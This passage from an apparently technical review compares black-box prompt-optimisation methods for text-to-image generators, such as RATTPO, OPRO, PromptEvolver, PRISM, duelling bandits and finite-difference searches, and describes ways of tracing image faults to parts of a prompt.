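1. In the first round, the language model writes eight paraphrases of the user's prompt. The generator makes ten images from each, and the program averages their scores.
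2. In every later round, an inference call shows the language model up to 16 of the best and 16 of the worst prompts so far, with their scores. The model writes four hypotheses about what would raise the score.
3. Four separate proposal calls each show the model the eight best prompts and one of the hypotheses. Each call produces two new prompts that keep the user's meaning.
4. The program scores the eight new prompts and adds them to the history. After 20 rounds, or 160 prompts, it returns the one with the highest average.

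In symbols, with $B_n$ for the best $n$ prompts and $W_n$ for the worst $n$, a round after the first is

$$\{h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4\} = f_{\text{infer}}(p_0, B_{16}, W_{16}), \qquad P_t = \bigcup_{k=1}^{4} f_{\text{propose}}(p_0, B_8, h_k)$$

The same language model performs $f_{\text{infer}}$ and $f_{\text{propose}}$, which differ only in their instructions. OPRO, as Kim, Cha and colleagues implement it for images, uses only $f_{\text{propose}}$, without the hypotheses.

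In practice, each hypothesis is advice about an aspect of the picture that the user left open or could have specified more fully, and the proposal calls supply the details. When the score was ImageReward, which predicts general human preference, one hypothesis for "a car drives on a road" was to specify the surroundings. The resulting prompt put a cream-coloured car on a sunny Mediterranean road among olive trees and lavender fields. When the score was DSG, one hypothesis for a raccoon with a cane and a garbage bag was to keep the two objects clearly separate, so the prompt put a narrow cane in one paw and described the bag as a separate object.

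Kim, Cha and colleagues compared the methods on four kinds of score. Besides ImageReward and DSG, they used LLMGrader, in which a multimodal language model marks images out of 100, and ViPer, which predicts one person's preferences from images that person liked and disliked. The table gives the final prompt's average score on fresh noise samples, after a budget of 160 prompts.

| Method | ImageReward | DSG | LLMGrader | ViPer |
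|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 0.813 | 0.475 | 86.0 | 0.497 |
| Paraphrasing | 1.062 | 0.617 | 90.2 | 0.592 |
| OPRO | 1.144 | 0.619 | 91.8 | 0.621 |
| EvoPrompt | 1.113 | 0.614 | 91.5 | 0.608 |
| GEPA | 1.084 | 0.590 | 90.0 | 0.577 |
| RATTPO | 1.191 | 0.650 | 93.6 | 0.694 |

RATTPO came first on every score, and with 80 prompts it already did better than every other method did with 160. Paraphrasing achieved 81% of RATTPO's gain on DSG, 66% on ImageReward, 55% on LLMGrader and 48% on ViPer. Feedback therefore seems to matter most when it is hard to guess which prompts will score well, as when the score reflects one person's taste.

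On DSG, OPRO scored almost the same as paraphrasing, so a list of good prompts and their total scores gave the language model hardly any useful information. When the experimenters added a handwritten description of DSG to OPRO's instructions, OPRO's score rose from 0.619 to 0.649, about the same as RATTPO's. OPT2I, which sees the answers to the individual questions, reached 0.643. The language model can therefore get the missing information from a person, from a detailed critic, or by testing its own guesses.

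The comparison was less fair to GEPA, which revises prompts by reflecting on feedback but here received only the score. GEPA performed poorly under this condition, and it might do better with written criticism. EvoPrompt, which combines and mutates prompts from a small population, also received only scores.

The results for individual users suggest that RATTPO learns something about the score. The experimenters optimised prompts for one ViPer user and scored the same images with the models of nine other users. RATTPO's gain was 0.197 for the intended user and 0.021 for the others, compared with 0.124 and 0.023 for OPRO. If RATTPO simply wrote more attractive prompts for everyone, its gain for the other users should also have been larger than OPRO's. However, these "users" are all versions of one preference model, and no person judged the final images.

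### Which part of RATTPO helps?

Kim, Cha and colleagues also changed parts of RATTPO one at a time while keeping the budget at 160 prompts.

| Version | ImageReward | DSG |
|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses (OPRO) | 1.144 | 0.619 |
| Longer history of good and bad prompts, no hypotheses | 1.141 | 0.632 |
| Four criticisms of the latest best prompt, written without its score | 1.179 | 0.623 |
| Four reflections on recent prompts and scores | 1.165 | 0.630 |
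| One hypothesis | 1.124 | 0.622 |
| Two hypotheses | 1.171 | 0.622 |
| Four hypotheses (RATTPO) | 1.191 | 0.650 |
| Eight hypotheses | 1.183 | 0.645 |
| Four hypotheses, inferred from good prompts only | 1.183 | 0.639 |
| Four hypotheses, with bad prompts also shown to the proposal calls | 1.174 | 0.632 |

A longer history did not help on ImageReward and gave less than half of RATTPO's benefit on DSG. The language model had the same evidence in both versions but used it better when it first had to state what the evidence implied.

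The search also needed more than one hypothesis. With only one, it did slightly worse on ImageReward than with none, probably because all eight prompts in a round then followed the same guess. This result also shows that advice to add detail can't alone explain RATTPO's success. RATTPO instructs the model to look for aspects of the picture that the user left open, and many of the test prompts were only about five words long, so they left a lot open. But the single-hypothesis version included much the same advice and gained nothing from it on ImageReward.

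On ImageReward, the four criticisms gave about three-quarters of the improvement over OPRO that the four hypotheses gave, even though the language model wrote the criticisms without seeing a score. General ideas about what makes a good picture may be enough for this score, as long as the search tries several of them. On DSG, the criticisms gave only about an eighth of the hypotheses' improvement, so comparing prompts that worked with prompts that failed seems to matter more there.

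Bad prompts help a language model infer what makes a prompt good, but they hurt when it writes new ones. This makes sense, because the model needs both good and bad examples to explain the difference, but tends to imitate whatever examples it sees when writing. Liu, Lin and colleagues had earlier found that including bad examples helped in a different task, where a language model wrote caption templates to help CLIP classify photographs. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 61.1% when the model saw 15 good and 15 bad templates, compared with 60.1% when it saw 30 good ones. Their method used a single call for both inference and writing, so the result doesn't conflict with RATTPO's.

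These findings may also explain why reasoning did not improve OPT2I's results. Mañas and colleagues asked the language model to reason briefly about why some objects had scored better than others before it wrote new prompts. The gain was 10.23%, compared with 10.34% without the reasoning. The model saw only the five best prompts and followed one line of reasoning, and both choices made RATTPO perform worse. It was also a much older model, Llama 2.

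Some differences in the table are too small to interpret. Each figure averages 64 requests, so four hypotheses may be no better than eight.

### Exploration and exploitation

Every search has to divide its budget between exploration (trying unfamiliar wordings) and exploitation (refining the best ones so far). A search can get stuck on a mediocre prompt if it explores too little, and it makes little use of earlier results if it explores too much.

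One way to adjust the balance is to change the language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. A temperature of 1 worked best in Yang and colleagues' tests of OPRO. At 0 and 0.5, OPRO often repeated the same instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and 2, the model often ignored the history.

The number of prompts per round also matters. Large rounds give more variety but fewer chances to learn from the results. Yang and colleagues kept the total fixed, tried five sizes between 1 and 16, and got the best results from eight instructions per step. Mañas and colleagues found that OPT2I did better with more rounds and fewer prompts in each, but the results got worse when they went as far as 150 rounds of one prompt each.

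A search can also restart from its starting prompts. In the CLIP experiment, Liu, Lin and colleagues divided 500 calls to the language model in different ways. The best arrangement was 50 short searches of ten steps. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower with 250 searches of two steps, and 1.3 points lower with five searches of 100 steps. RATTPO does something similar within one search. It uses four hypotheses to explore four directions in each round, while a shared list of good prompts keeps the rewrites close to what has worked.

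The choice of language model also affects the balance. Mañas and colleagues were surprised that Llama 2 produced larger gains than GPT-3.5, which was generally the stronger model. GPT-3.5's revisions were shorter and closer to the user's wording, so it probably explored less. The researchers had also developed the instructions on Llama 2, which may have given that model an advantage.

Very small models seem to struggle as optimisers. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters alongside Google's Gemini Pro, and describes the limitations of the small models. Above some level of ability, a more powerful model may not help much. RATTPO's gain on ImageReward was 0.378 with GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.394 with Llama 4 Maverick and 0.434 with Mistral Small 4. On DSG, Llama 4 Maverick came first and Mistral Small 4 last. RATTPO beat OPRO and paraphrasing with all three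 models, and also when the experimenters replaced the image generator with FLUX.1-schnell.

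## How do random, evolutionary and finite-difference searches work on prompts?

The simplest prompt search replaces a randomly chosen word in the user's prompt with a random word from a vocabulary, then generates and scores images from the new prompt. If the average score rises, the program keeps the new prompt. Otherwise it returns to the old one and tries another replacement. This random search needs no language model and is a useful baseline, because a more elaborate method should beat it with the same number of images.

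Most possible replacements are bad. "Three red cups on a blue table" has seven words, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives about 70,000 ways to change one of them. A budget of 160 prompts covers about 0.2% of these. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) points out that a random replacement loses whatever the old word contributed, and that the size of the change depends only on the vocabulary. The search can also get stuck at a prompt that no single replacement improves. OPT2I repaired "a horse riding an astronaut" by rewriting the whole description, and a search that changes one word at a time would have to pass through several nonsensical prompts to reach the same result.

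### A genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts and makes new ones by crossover, which combines two parents, and mutation, which alters the result. In the basic version for text, crossover takes the word at each position from one parent or the other, and mutation replaces words at random. Mixing two prompts this way rarely produces a good one, so newer methods such as EvoPrompt, which RATTPO beat, use a language model for both steps.

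Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, use a genetic algorithm for prompt inversion, the task of finding a prompt that makes a generator reproduce a given image. Someone might want this in order to make variations on a reference picture. The generator in their main experiments was FLUX.2-klein, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the prompts:

1. Qwen3-VL looks at the target image and writes ten descriptions of about 50 words in a single reply. The instructions tell it to emphasise different aspects of the image in each.
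2. To choose a parent, the program draws two prompts at random and takes the one with the higher score. This is called tournament selection. The program chooses the second parent in the same way.
3. Qwen3-VL performs the crossover. It keeps the details on which the parents agree, checks the target image where they differ, and writes one combined prompt.
4. With a probability of 10%, the child also undergoes mutation. Qwen3-VL compares it with the target again and makes one to three changes, such as correcting an error or replacing a vague term.
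5. The generator makes three images from the child, and the program measures how similar each is to the target.
6. After ten children, the program ranks them together with the ten older prompts and keeps the best ten. It returns the best prompt after five such generations.

The score in step 5, which genetic algorithms call fitness, is

$$f(p) = \frac{s(I,\hat I_1) + s(I,\hat I_2) + s(I,\hat I_3)}{3}$$

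where $I$ is the target, $\hat I_1$ to $\hat I_3$ are the images generated from prompt $p$, and $s$ is a measure of similarity between two images.

Tournament selection favours good prompts without excluding mediocre ones. If each draw takes two different prompts from a population of ten and keeps the better one, the best prompt is chosen as a parent in 20% of draws, the fifth-best in 11%, and the worst never. A mediocre prompt may contain an accurate detail that the best prompt lacks, and crossover can pass it on.

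Step 6 selects from both the older prompts and their children, so the search never loses the highest-scoring prompt it has found. The program also stores each score, so it doesn't have to re-evaluate surviving prompts. However, a prompt whose three images happened to score unusually well keeps its inflated average for the rest of the run.

In one example, the target was a photograph of a lorry on a building site. An early prompt gave the company's name and the colour of the skip. The final prompt added the number plate, the recycling logos and the "LTD" after the name.

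### Sixty evolved prompts against sixty written at once

The first population and five generations of children total 60 prompts. As a baseline, Buchnick and colleagues had Qwen3-VL write 60 prompts at once, scored them all on the same generator and kept the best. This tests whether evolution improves on sampling many prompts from a capable language model, much like the paraphrasing baseline for OPT2I.

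The experiment used 100 images from each of five collections. The table gives the CLIP similarity between each target image and its reconstructions, where 1 is a perfect match. The evolved prompts come from a search guided by CLIP similarity.

| Method | Lexica (AI-made images) | MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | CelebA (portraits) | Flickr8K (photographs) | LAION-400M (web images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
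| PEZ | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| VGD | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| STEPS | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 60 prompts at once | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PromptEvolver | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On every collection, evolution scored 0.04 or 0.05 higher than the best of 60 prompts written at once, and it scored higher on 455 of the 500 images. Both methods return the best of 60 noisy averages, so luck should inflate their scores by similar amounts.

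The first four rows are harder to interpret. Buchnick and colleagues compare only how closely the images match the target, not image quality, because the earlier methods were built for other generators. Qwen3-VL is also a stronger model than the ones inside the earlier methods. On DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to agree with human judgement, the earlier methods scored between 0.62 and 0.72, the 60 prompts written at once scored 0.76 to 0.78, and a search guided by DreamSim scored 0.77 to 0.80. Most of the improvement over the earlier methods on DreamSim came without any evolution.

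The results of evolution also depended on the score used to guide it. When CLIP similarity guided the search, DreamSim was 0.01 lower on all five collections than with the 60 prompts written at once. The difference is small, but it suggests that part of the gain in CLIP similarity came from features that raise the CLIP score but don't matter to people.

A study with 94 volunteers supports this. Volunteers saw the target with one reconstruction from each method and chose the closer one. They chose the evolved version in 521 of 956 comparisons, or 54.5%. The evolved images came in equal shares from searches guided by four similarity measures, and by those measures evolution had won on about 80% of images. Volunteers chose the evolved version 62.9% of the time for Lexica but only 43.8% for the portraits. Without Lexica, the overall figure falls to 52.3%. The reported p-value of 0.003 comes from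 a test that treats all 956 choices as independent, but each volunteer made about ten of them and most pairs of images appeared about twice.

Changing the details of the algorithm made little difference. Shorter instructions lowered the CLIP similarity from 0.83 to 0.82, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL more than doubled the running time without raising the similarity. Increasing the chance of mutation from 10% to 50% raised the similarity from 0.829 to 0.834. A 50% chance would probably have destroyed good prompts if words were replaced at random, but here the model changes only what looks wrong.

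Showing Qwen3-VL the images that the parent prompts had produced also made no difference. In the standard version it is given only the target image, so it has no information about the generator's errors, and the generator's output affects only which prompts survive. This limits the search to details that Qwen3-VL includes in a prompt. For a picture of a man with an untied bow tie, no prompt in the run mentioned that the tie was undone, so selection could not recover that detail.

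### Parallel refinement with PRISM

In *Automated Black-Box Prompt Engineering for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, He, Robey and colleagues (2024) took a different approach to the same task with a method called PRISM (unrelated to the 2026 training method of that name). PRISM runs several conversations, or streams, in parallel. In each round of a stream, a vision-language model writes a prompt for a reference image, the generator makes one image from it, and a second vision-language model scores how similar the two images are. The first model then uses the stream's history of prompts, images and scores to write a better prompt. For a single reference image, PRISM used six streams of five rounds, or 30 prompts. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) later tested the same arrangement in a comparison of search methods.

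A score from one image per prompt is very noisy, so PRISM finishes by re-evaluating the prompts with the best scores and returning the one that then does best. This uses fewer images than PromptEvolver, which makes three for every prompt, but a good prompt may never be re-evaluated if its first image happens to be poor.

The streams do not exchange information, so if one finds the right wording for the background and another for the subject, PRISM can't combine them, whereas a genetic algorithm can. But separate streams are less likely to settle on the same mediocre prompt. In He and colleagues' tests, adding streams improved the results steadily, while adding rounds helped overall but less consistently.

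GPT-4V did both the writing and the judging, and SDXL-Turbo generated the images during the search. The finished prompts were then run on other generators. The table shows CLIP similarity for 100 target images made by Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL-Turbo | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions | 0.710 | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| PEZ | 0.746 | 0.726 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
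| CLIP Interrogator | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.719 |
| Liu, Lin and colleagues' method | 0.713 | 0.720 | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| PRISM | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.741 | 0.767 |

PRISM came first only on DALL-E 3, the strongest of the four generators. CLIP Interrogator, which adds keywords from a ready-made list to a caption, did best on the other three. He and colleagues attribute this to a list that suits Stable Diffusion, which also produced the target images. This explanation fits PRISM's loss on DALL-E 2 less well than its other two losses. DALL-E 2 refused 17% of CLIP Interrogator's prompts but only 2% of PRISM's.

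On SDXL-Turbo, PRISM's similarity was 0.776, compared with 0.756 for prompts that GPT-4V wrote without feedback. PRISM could choose from 30 candidates, so some of this small gain may come from more tries. PromptEvolver's baseline controls for the number of tries, but Buchnick and colleagues did not include PRISM in their comparison.

### Duels instead of scores

In *Automatic Prompt Engineering for Scalable Prompt Inversion in Text-to-Image Ad Generation*, Ding, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed a version called PRISM-DUEL, which makes variations on a human-designed advertisement. They consider language models unreliable at judging image quality without examples, so their judge only has to choose between two images and give a reason. A duelling bandit algorithm uses these choices to find the best prompt.

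The name "duelling bandit" comes from gambling. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each pull costs money, so the gambler has to balance testing the machines against playing the one that seems best. In a duelling bandit, the gambler chooses two machines each turn and learns only which one did better, not what either paid out. When the method is applied to prompts, each machine is a prompt, and a duel compares an image from one prompt with an image from another. The aim is to find a prompt that wins more than half of its duels against each of the others.

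Duelling every pair of 60 prompts would take at least 1,770 duels. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which deals with prompts for language models, uses Double Thompson Sampling to choose the pairs. For each pair, the program keeps a range of plausible win rates based on the duels so far. It draws a random value from each range, picks a prompt that does well under those values, then makes fresh draws to find a strong opponent.

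This directs the duels towards prompts that might still turn out to be the best. Suppose one prompt has won one of two duels against a rival and another has won 10 of 20, so both have won half. If every win rate was equally plausible at the start, a win rate drawn at random for the first prompt exceeds 70% about 22% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the second. The first prompt is therefore picked for duels more often.

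A duelling bandit can also be part of an evolutionary search. Wu and colleagues mutate the prompts that win most often and add the new versions to the pool. In *Duel-Evolve* (2026), the same language model compares candidates and writes new ones from a few chosen parents. The candidates can be programs or proofs as well as prompts.

In the mathematics, a wrong verdict is random noise, which averages out over more duels. But a judge that tends to favour the first image makes a systematic error. Shuffling the order of the images turns this error into random noise, though the program then needs more duels to average it out.

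Ding and colleagues tested PRISM-DUEL with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. They report that it consistently outperformed strong baselines on how faithfully the images matched the reference and how readable the prompts were.

### Estimating a slope from two scores

If a list of numbers $\theta$ represents the prompt, a search can estimate which way to change it. The numbers might be the embeddings of the prompt's words. The program moves all the numbers a small distance in a random direction, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the scores:

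$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta+\mu u) - f(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

Here $f$ is the score, $u$ is the random direction, $\mu$ sets the step size, and $\hat g$ is an estimate of the gradient. This is a finite-difference estimate because it replaces an exact slope with the difference in score between two nearby points.

Take a $\theta$ with only two numbers, $\mu = 0.1$ and $u = (1, -1)$. The program first raises the first number by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, and gets a score of 0.62. It then does the reverse and gets 0.58:

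$$\hat g = \frac{0.62 - 0.58}{2 \times 0.1}\,(1,-1) = 0.2 \times (1,-1) = (0.2,\,-0.2)$$

The search should therefore raise the first number and lower the second.

Testing one direction isn't enough to tell which number affected the score. If the true gradient were (0.2, 0), meaning only the first number mattered, the two scores would still differ by 0.04 and the estimate would still be (0.2, −0.2). Testing $u = (1, 1)$ as well would give (0.2, 0.2), and the average of the two estimates is (0.2, 0), the true gradient. With many numbers, the program picks directions at random and relies on the errors cancelling over many steps. When every entry of $u$ is randomly 1 or −1, the method is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA.

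These errors grow with the length of the list, because the estimate for each number also includes the effects of changing all the others. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the variance of the estimate is proportional to the number of dimensions. A prompt of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 dimensions. The program could avoid mixing the effects by testing one number at a time, but that would take more than 15,000 scores per step. The same problem appeared in *ZIP* (2025), which tuned prompts for vision-language models on 11 datasets and found that the gradient-free method did worse as the number of prompt parameters increased.

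### Noise and flat scores

The example above assumed exact scores, but each score depends on the noise samples behind the images. Suppose that changing the seed typically moves an image's score by 0.10 (one standard deviation), and that the true difference between the two sides is 0.04. With one image on each side, the measured difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.14$$

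This is more than three times the difference the program must detect. If the noise follows a bell curve, the estimate points the wrong way 39% of the time. Ten images on each side reduce this to 19%, and 50 on each side reduce it to about 2%. Using 50 on each side requires 100 images per direction, and the search needs many directions.

Using the same seeds on both sides of a comparison makes the difference in scores less noisy, because a favourable noise sample then raises both scores. If the two scores for a seed had a correlation of 0.9, one image on each side would be as informative as ten on each side with independent seeds. The standard formulas assume that both evaluations share the same random sample, which is impossible on a service that hides the seed.

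A larger $\mu$ also reduces the effect of noise. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an error bound in which the noise variance is divided by $\mu^2$, so doubling $\mu$ cuts that part of the error to a quarter. But the program then measures the slope over a wider region and may miss detail close to the current prompt.

Finite differences give no slope when a small change to the prompt leaves the score constant. If both sides score 0.60, the difference is zero and so is $\hat g$, whatever direction the program tried. This can happen with DSG, which only moves in steps such as 2/6 to 3/6, or with a grader that gives 90 to every decent image. Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, list this among the main reasons that finite differences fail with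 black-box scores.

Averaging over many images restores some slope in principle, since a small change might raise the share of images with the right number of cups from 40% to 44%. But with independent seeds, it takes about 1,200 images on each side to distinguish those two rates as reliably as 50 did in the earlier example.

Random and evolutionary searches also gain no information when prompts score the same, but they can make large changes. Rewriting a sentence may turn a prompt that always fails into one that often succeeds, even if every small step between them scores the same.

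### The link to policy gradients

Qiu and colleagues proved that a common finite-difference estimate is the same as a basic method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. There, a policy is a rule for choosing actions at random, and learning makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The method, called REINFORCE, compares each reward with a baseline $b$. For a policy that chooses $x = \theta + \mu u$, with $u$ drawn from a normal distribution, its estimate from one action is

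$$\hat g = \frac{f(x) - b}{\mu}\,u$$

If $b = f(\theta)$, the score at the current point, this is the one-sided finite difference, which compares that score with the score at one moved point.

Subtracting a baseline score reduces the noise in the estimate. With a score of 0.62, $\mu = 0.1$ and no baseline, the estimate would be 6.2 times $u$. With a baseline of 0.60, it is 0.2 times $u$. Both estimates are correct on average over all directions, but the first varies much more from one direction to the next.

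Qiu and colleagues derived two improvements from this. They use the average of recent scores as the baseline, because a single score is noisy, and they reuse old evaluations in each new estimate. Reusing old evaluations introduces some bias because $\theta$ has changed since then. In a test of fooling an image classifier, the average baseline alone roughly halved the number of steps, and both changes together cut it to between a sixth and a little over a third of the original, depending on the update rule. Qiu and colleagues did not test image prompts.

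The link matters for prompts because REINFORCE does not need numerical actions. The numbers in $\theta$ could set the probabilities of choosing particular words, so every candidate would be ordinary text that a closed service accepts.

Liu, Lang and colleagues argue that finite-difference methods are "underexplored, not underpowered". They think variance is mainly a problem when training a model's weights, and that prompts and images are easier to optimise because they have far fewer dimensions. They also recommend searching in a small subspace, so that the program varies a few combinations of numbers instead of all of them. But a prompt with thousands of dimensions, though small compared with a model's weights, is still large for a search limited to 160 candidates. They also call on researchers to report results at a fixed number of evaluations, which would help to show whether such a search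 is practical.

### Uses on images and prompts

Most applications change something other than the words of an image prompt. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) tests SPSA and related methods on visual prompts, which are patterns added to an input image to help a black-box model classify it. Because SPSA's estimates can be noisy, the paper uses a version that corrects them with momentum from earlier steps. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) applies finite differences to the embeddings of a language model's prompt to make the output less toxic.

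Chang and Ye give the most direct evidence on image generators, though they keep the prompt fixed and optimise the noise sample. They compared three ordinary finite-difference methods with drawing several random noise samples and keeping the best. Across two generators and five tasks, including counting objects and drawing legible text, random draws did better in 29 of the 30 comparisons. With SDXL-Turbo, the text score was 0.478 for random draws and at most 0.424 for the finite-difference methods. The gradient estimates were often so inaccurate that they pushed the noise outside the range the generator had learned to handle.

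Their own finite-difference method, ZeNOVA, beat the random draws on all five tasks with both generators. It starts with large steps, which can get past flat regions, and gradually shortens them. It also controls the overall size of the noise and sometimes tries a fresh random sample. On the text task it scored 0.511. This depended partly on the fresh samples, since removing them lowered the score to 0.441. Removing the large early steps as well lowered it to 0.376.

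These estimates are hard to apply to a text prompt on a closed service, because the service accepts only words and a program can't add 0.1 to an embedding. Someone with the weights can change the embedding, but can usually compute a real gradient too. Finite differences on embeddings are therefore most useful when the generator is open but the critic is not, or when there is too little memory to compute the gradient.

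*ConceptMix++* (2025) applies a looser version of finite differences to ordinary text. It treats a set of scored prompts as the points of a finite difference, and a language model infers from them how to change the best prompt. This is close to what OPRO and OPT2I do. Words don't allow arbitrarily small steps, and *ConceptMix++* warns that a single update can make the images much worse, so it starts each update from the best prompt found so far.

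## How is a failure traced to the part of the prompt that caused it?

Images with different faults can get the same total score, so the score alone doesn't show which phrase in the prompt to change. In the earlier example, two red cups on a bare floor scored 2/6 for the prompt "three red cups on a blue table". A blue table with no cups would also score 2/6, because both facts about the table pass and everything about the cups fails or isn't asked.

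A critic can identify which of the user's requirements an image fails to meet, but the search also depends on finding which words in the prompt caused the failure. These are often the words that state the unmet requirement, but not always. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table". After a language model had rewritten the prompt, the generator added a coffee table to the picture, probably because of the phrase that was only meant to give the aquarium's size.

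### Checking each proposition

Each DSG question checks a requirement set by a phrase in the prompt, so a failed question identifies the phrase that the image doesn't satisfy. For the image of two cups on the bare floor, the failed questions correspond to "three" and "table".

The dependency graph keeps this list short. Without it, the vision-language model would probably also answer that the table is not blue and that the cups are not on it, so one missing table would be recorded as three faults. The rewriter might then emphasise "blue" and "on", although neither word was the problem.

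However, skipping questions can hide a fault. Once a new prompt produces a table, the cups may turn out to be beside it. Liu, Ma and colleagues point out that an optimiser can get stuck repeatedly adding a missing object without ever describing the layout. Their method, TARA, therefore returns skipped relations and actions to the repair list without changing the score. Leaving out this step lowered TARA's result on DSG by 1.3 points. Of the failures TARA diagnosed, 29.9% were missing objects, 27.1% were wrong relations and 23.0% were wrong attributes.

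DSG would miss the coffee table because nobody requested it. Its questions also point to the phrase that states a requirement, which may not be the phrase that caused the fault. If the prompt asked for "three red cups on a small blue table" and the generator drew only two cups, the failed question would point to "three", but "small" might have left no room for the third cup.

### Deleting and splitting

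One way to test whether part of a prompt caused a fault is to remove it and see whether the fault goes away. For a prompt with eight elements, a program could delete each element in turn and generate images from the eight shortened prompts. If the picture comes out right only when "small" is missing, that word was probably involved in the fault.

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Visual Assessment for Text-to-Image Generation Models*, narrow down the cause by repeated halving. Their tool, DyEval, helps people look for weaknesses in generators. When a prompt fails, it works as follows:

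1. A language model converts the prompt into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them.
2. The program splits the graph in two and keeps each attribute with its object. It separates the relations first, then the objects and attributes.
3. A language model turns each half back into a sentence, the generator makes images from it, and a person decides whether they are right.
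4. If a half fails, the program splits that half again. If both halves pass, it keeps one half whole and adds back parts of the other, then does the same with the halves exchanged.
5. The process ends when the program reaches single elements.

For example, one split of a prompt about a fluffy white cat puts its bright blue eyes in one half and its position, watching birds from a windowsill, in the other. Both halves include the fluffy white cat because its eyes and position depend on it.

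If one of eight elements causes the failure by itself, the program makes three splits and tests both halves each time, for a total of six tests. With the four images per prompt that Mi and colleagues used, that is 24 images. Deleting one element at a time would take eight tests. Halving saves more tests on longer prompts. With 64 elements, it would take 12 tests, compared with 64 by deletion. These counts assume even splits, which real prompts don't always allow.

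In one case, Stable Diffusion 3 failed on a prompt for a luxurious silk kimono with floral embroidery in vibrant colours. The program removed details step by step until only "A kimono" was left, and the model still failed.

Some faults appear only when parts of a prompt are combined. Stable Diffusion 3 also failed on "A tiny black crescent moon within a big white cloud", but it could draw the moon alone and the cloud alone. The program then kept the moon and gradually simplified the description of the cloud. A big cloud, a white cloud and a plain cloud all failed, so the problem was putting this moon and a cloud in the same picture, not the cloud's size or colour.

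A fault that needs two elements together takes more tests to find. If a prompt has eight elements and the two responsible are in different halves, each half passes when tested alone. The program then searches each half while keeping the other whole, which takes four tests per half and brings the total to ten tests, or 40 images. Deleting one element at a time would find the same pair in eight tests, because removing either one makes the failure disappear. But deletion does not work when a prompt contains two independent faults. Removing one leaves the other, so every shortened prompt still fails, whereas halving can trace each fault separately.

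Both methods depend on reliable pass/fail judgements, and judgements based on four images aren't very reliable. Mi and colleagues counted a prompt as a failure if fewer than three of its four images were right. If the same rule applies at every split, a part that the generator draws correctly 80% of the time will fail by chance 18% of the time, and one that it draws correctly only 60% of the time will pass 48% of the time. If the half containing the part that caused the failure passes by chance, both halves pass, and the program starts looking for a failure-causing combination that doesn't exist.

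Shortening a prompt also simplifies the whole scene. A crowded prompt might fail because the generator can't manage so many things at once, in which case almost any deletion would help. Even correctly identifying the cause may not suggest a repair. The prompt "A kimono" can't be shortened any further, and Mi and colleagues link its failure to Stable Diffusion 3's general difficulty with human bodies.

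### Diagnosis by a multimodal model

A multimodal model can suggest a cause without all these tests. Liu, Ji and colleagues used one to find out where language models go wrong when they expand short prompts. An expansion can read well but describe something impossible. For example, an expansion of "a glass of water turned upside down" might describe the water hanging in mid-air.

Their method, FaithRewriter, has a generator draw the expanded prompt, because a mistake that is hard to notice in the text may be obvious in the picture. They call this picture a visual anchor. The multimodal model compares it with the user's original prompt and discards the case if there is no clear failure. Otherwise it gives three pieces of information:

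- the type of fault, from a list of six: spatial layout, attributes on the wrong object, physical behaviour, counting and geometry, things that should be absent, and implied meanings
- the evidence in the image
- the part of the expanded prompt that caused the fault.

The model then revises the expanded prompt, and the generator makes a new image from it. A judge accepts the revision only if it fixes the fault, keeps everything the user asked for and introduces no new errors.

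About 55% to 65% of the expanded prompts produced a clear failure, and 35% to 45% of all candidates became accepted revisions. So roughly a third of the diagnosed failures had no acceptable repair, even though the model had generated an explanation for each one.

This process is too slow to run for every user, so Liu, Ji and colleagues used the accepted revisions to train a small language model that rewrites prompts without seeing an image. They also trained versions with parts of the process removed. They then had Gemini 3 Pro answer questions about the resulting images to measure how well the images matched the prompts.

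| Training data for the rewriter | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text-only expansions | 66.37 |
| Expansions that a language model criticised and revised without an image | 66.52 |
| Revisions made after looking at the image | 68.14 |
| The same, keeping only revisions that passed the final check | 69.61 |
| The same, with the flawed expansions as examples of what to avoid | 70.83 |

Criticism without an image barely helped. Adding the image improved results, and checking the repair improved them by nearly as much again. Two other judging models ranked the five versions in the same order. No version omitted only the step of naming the responsible text, so the experiment doesn't show whether that step matters or whether seeing the fault is enough.

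The 62 participants in a study also preferred FaithRewriter's images, giving them an average rank of 1.41 out of four, compared with 2.36 for images from a rewriter trained on text-only expansions and 3.55 for images from the users' own prompts.

### GenPilot

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPilot*, combined question answering, diagnosis and search in one system. A multimodal model, Qwen2-VL-72B, performs most of the steps under different instructions, and the image generator stays fixed. GenPilot begins by generating an image from the user's prompt and tracing its errors:

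1. It divides the prompt into sentence pieces. These are larger than DSG's propositions, so a piece can contain several objects and the relation between them.
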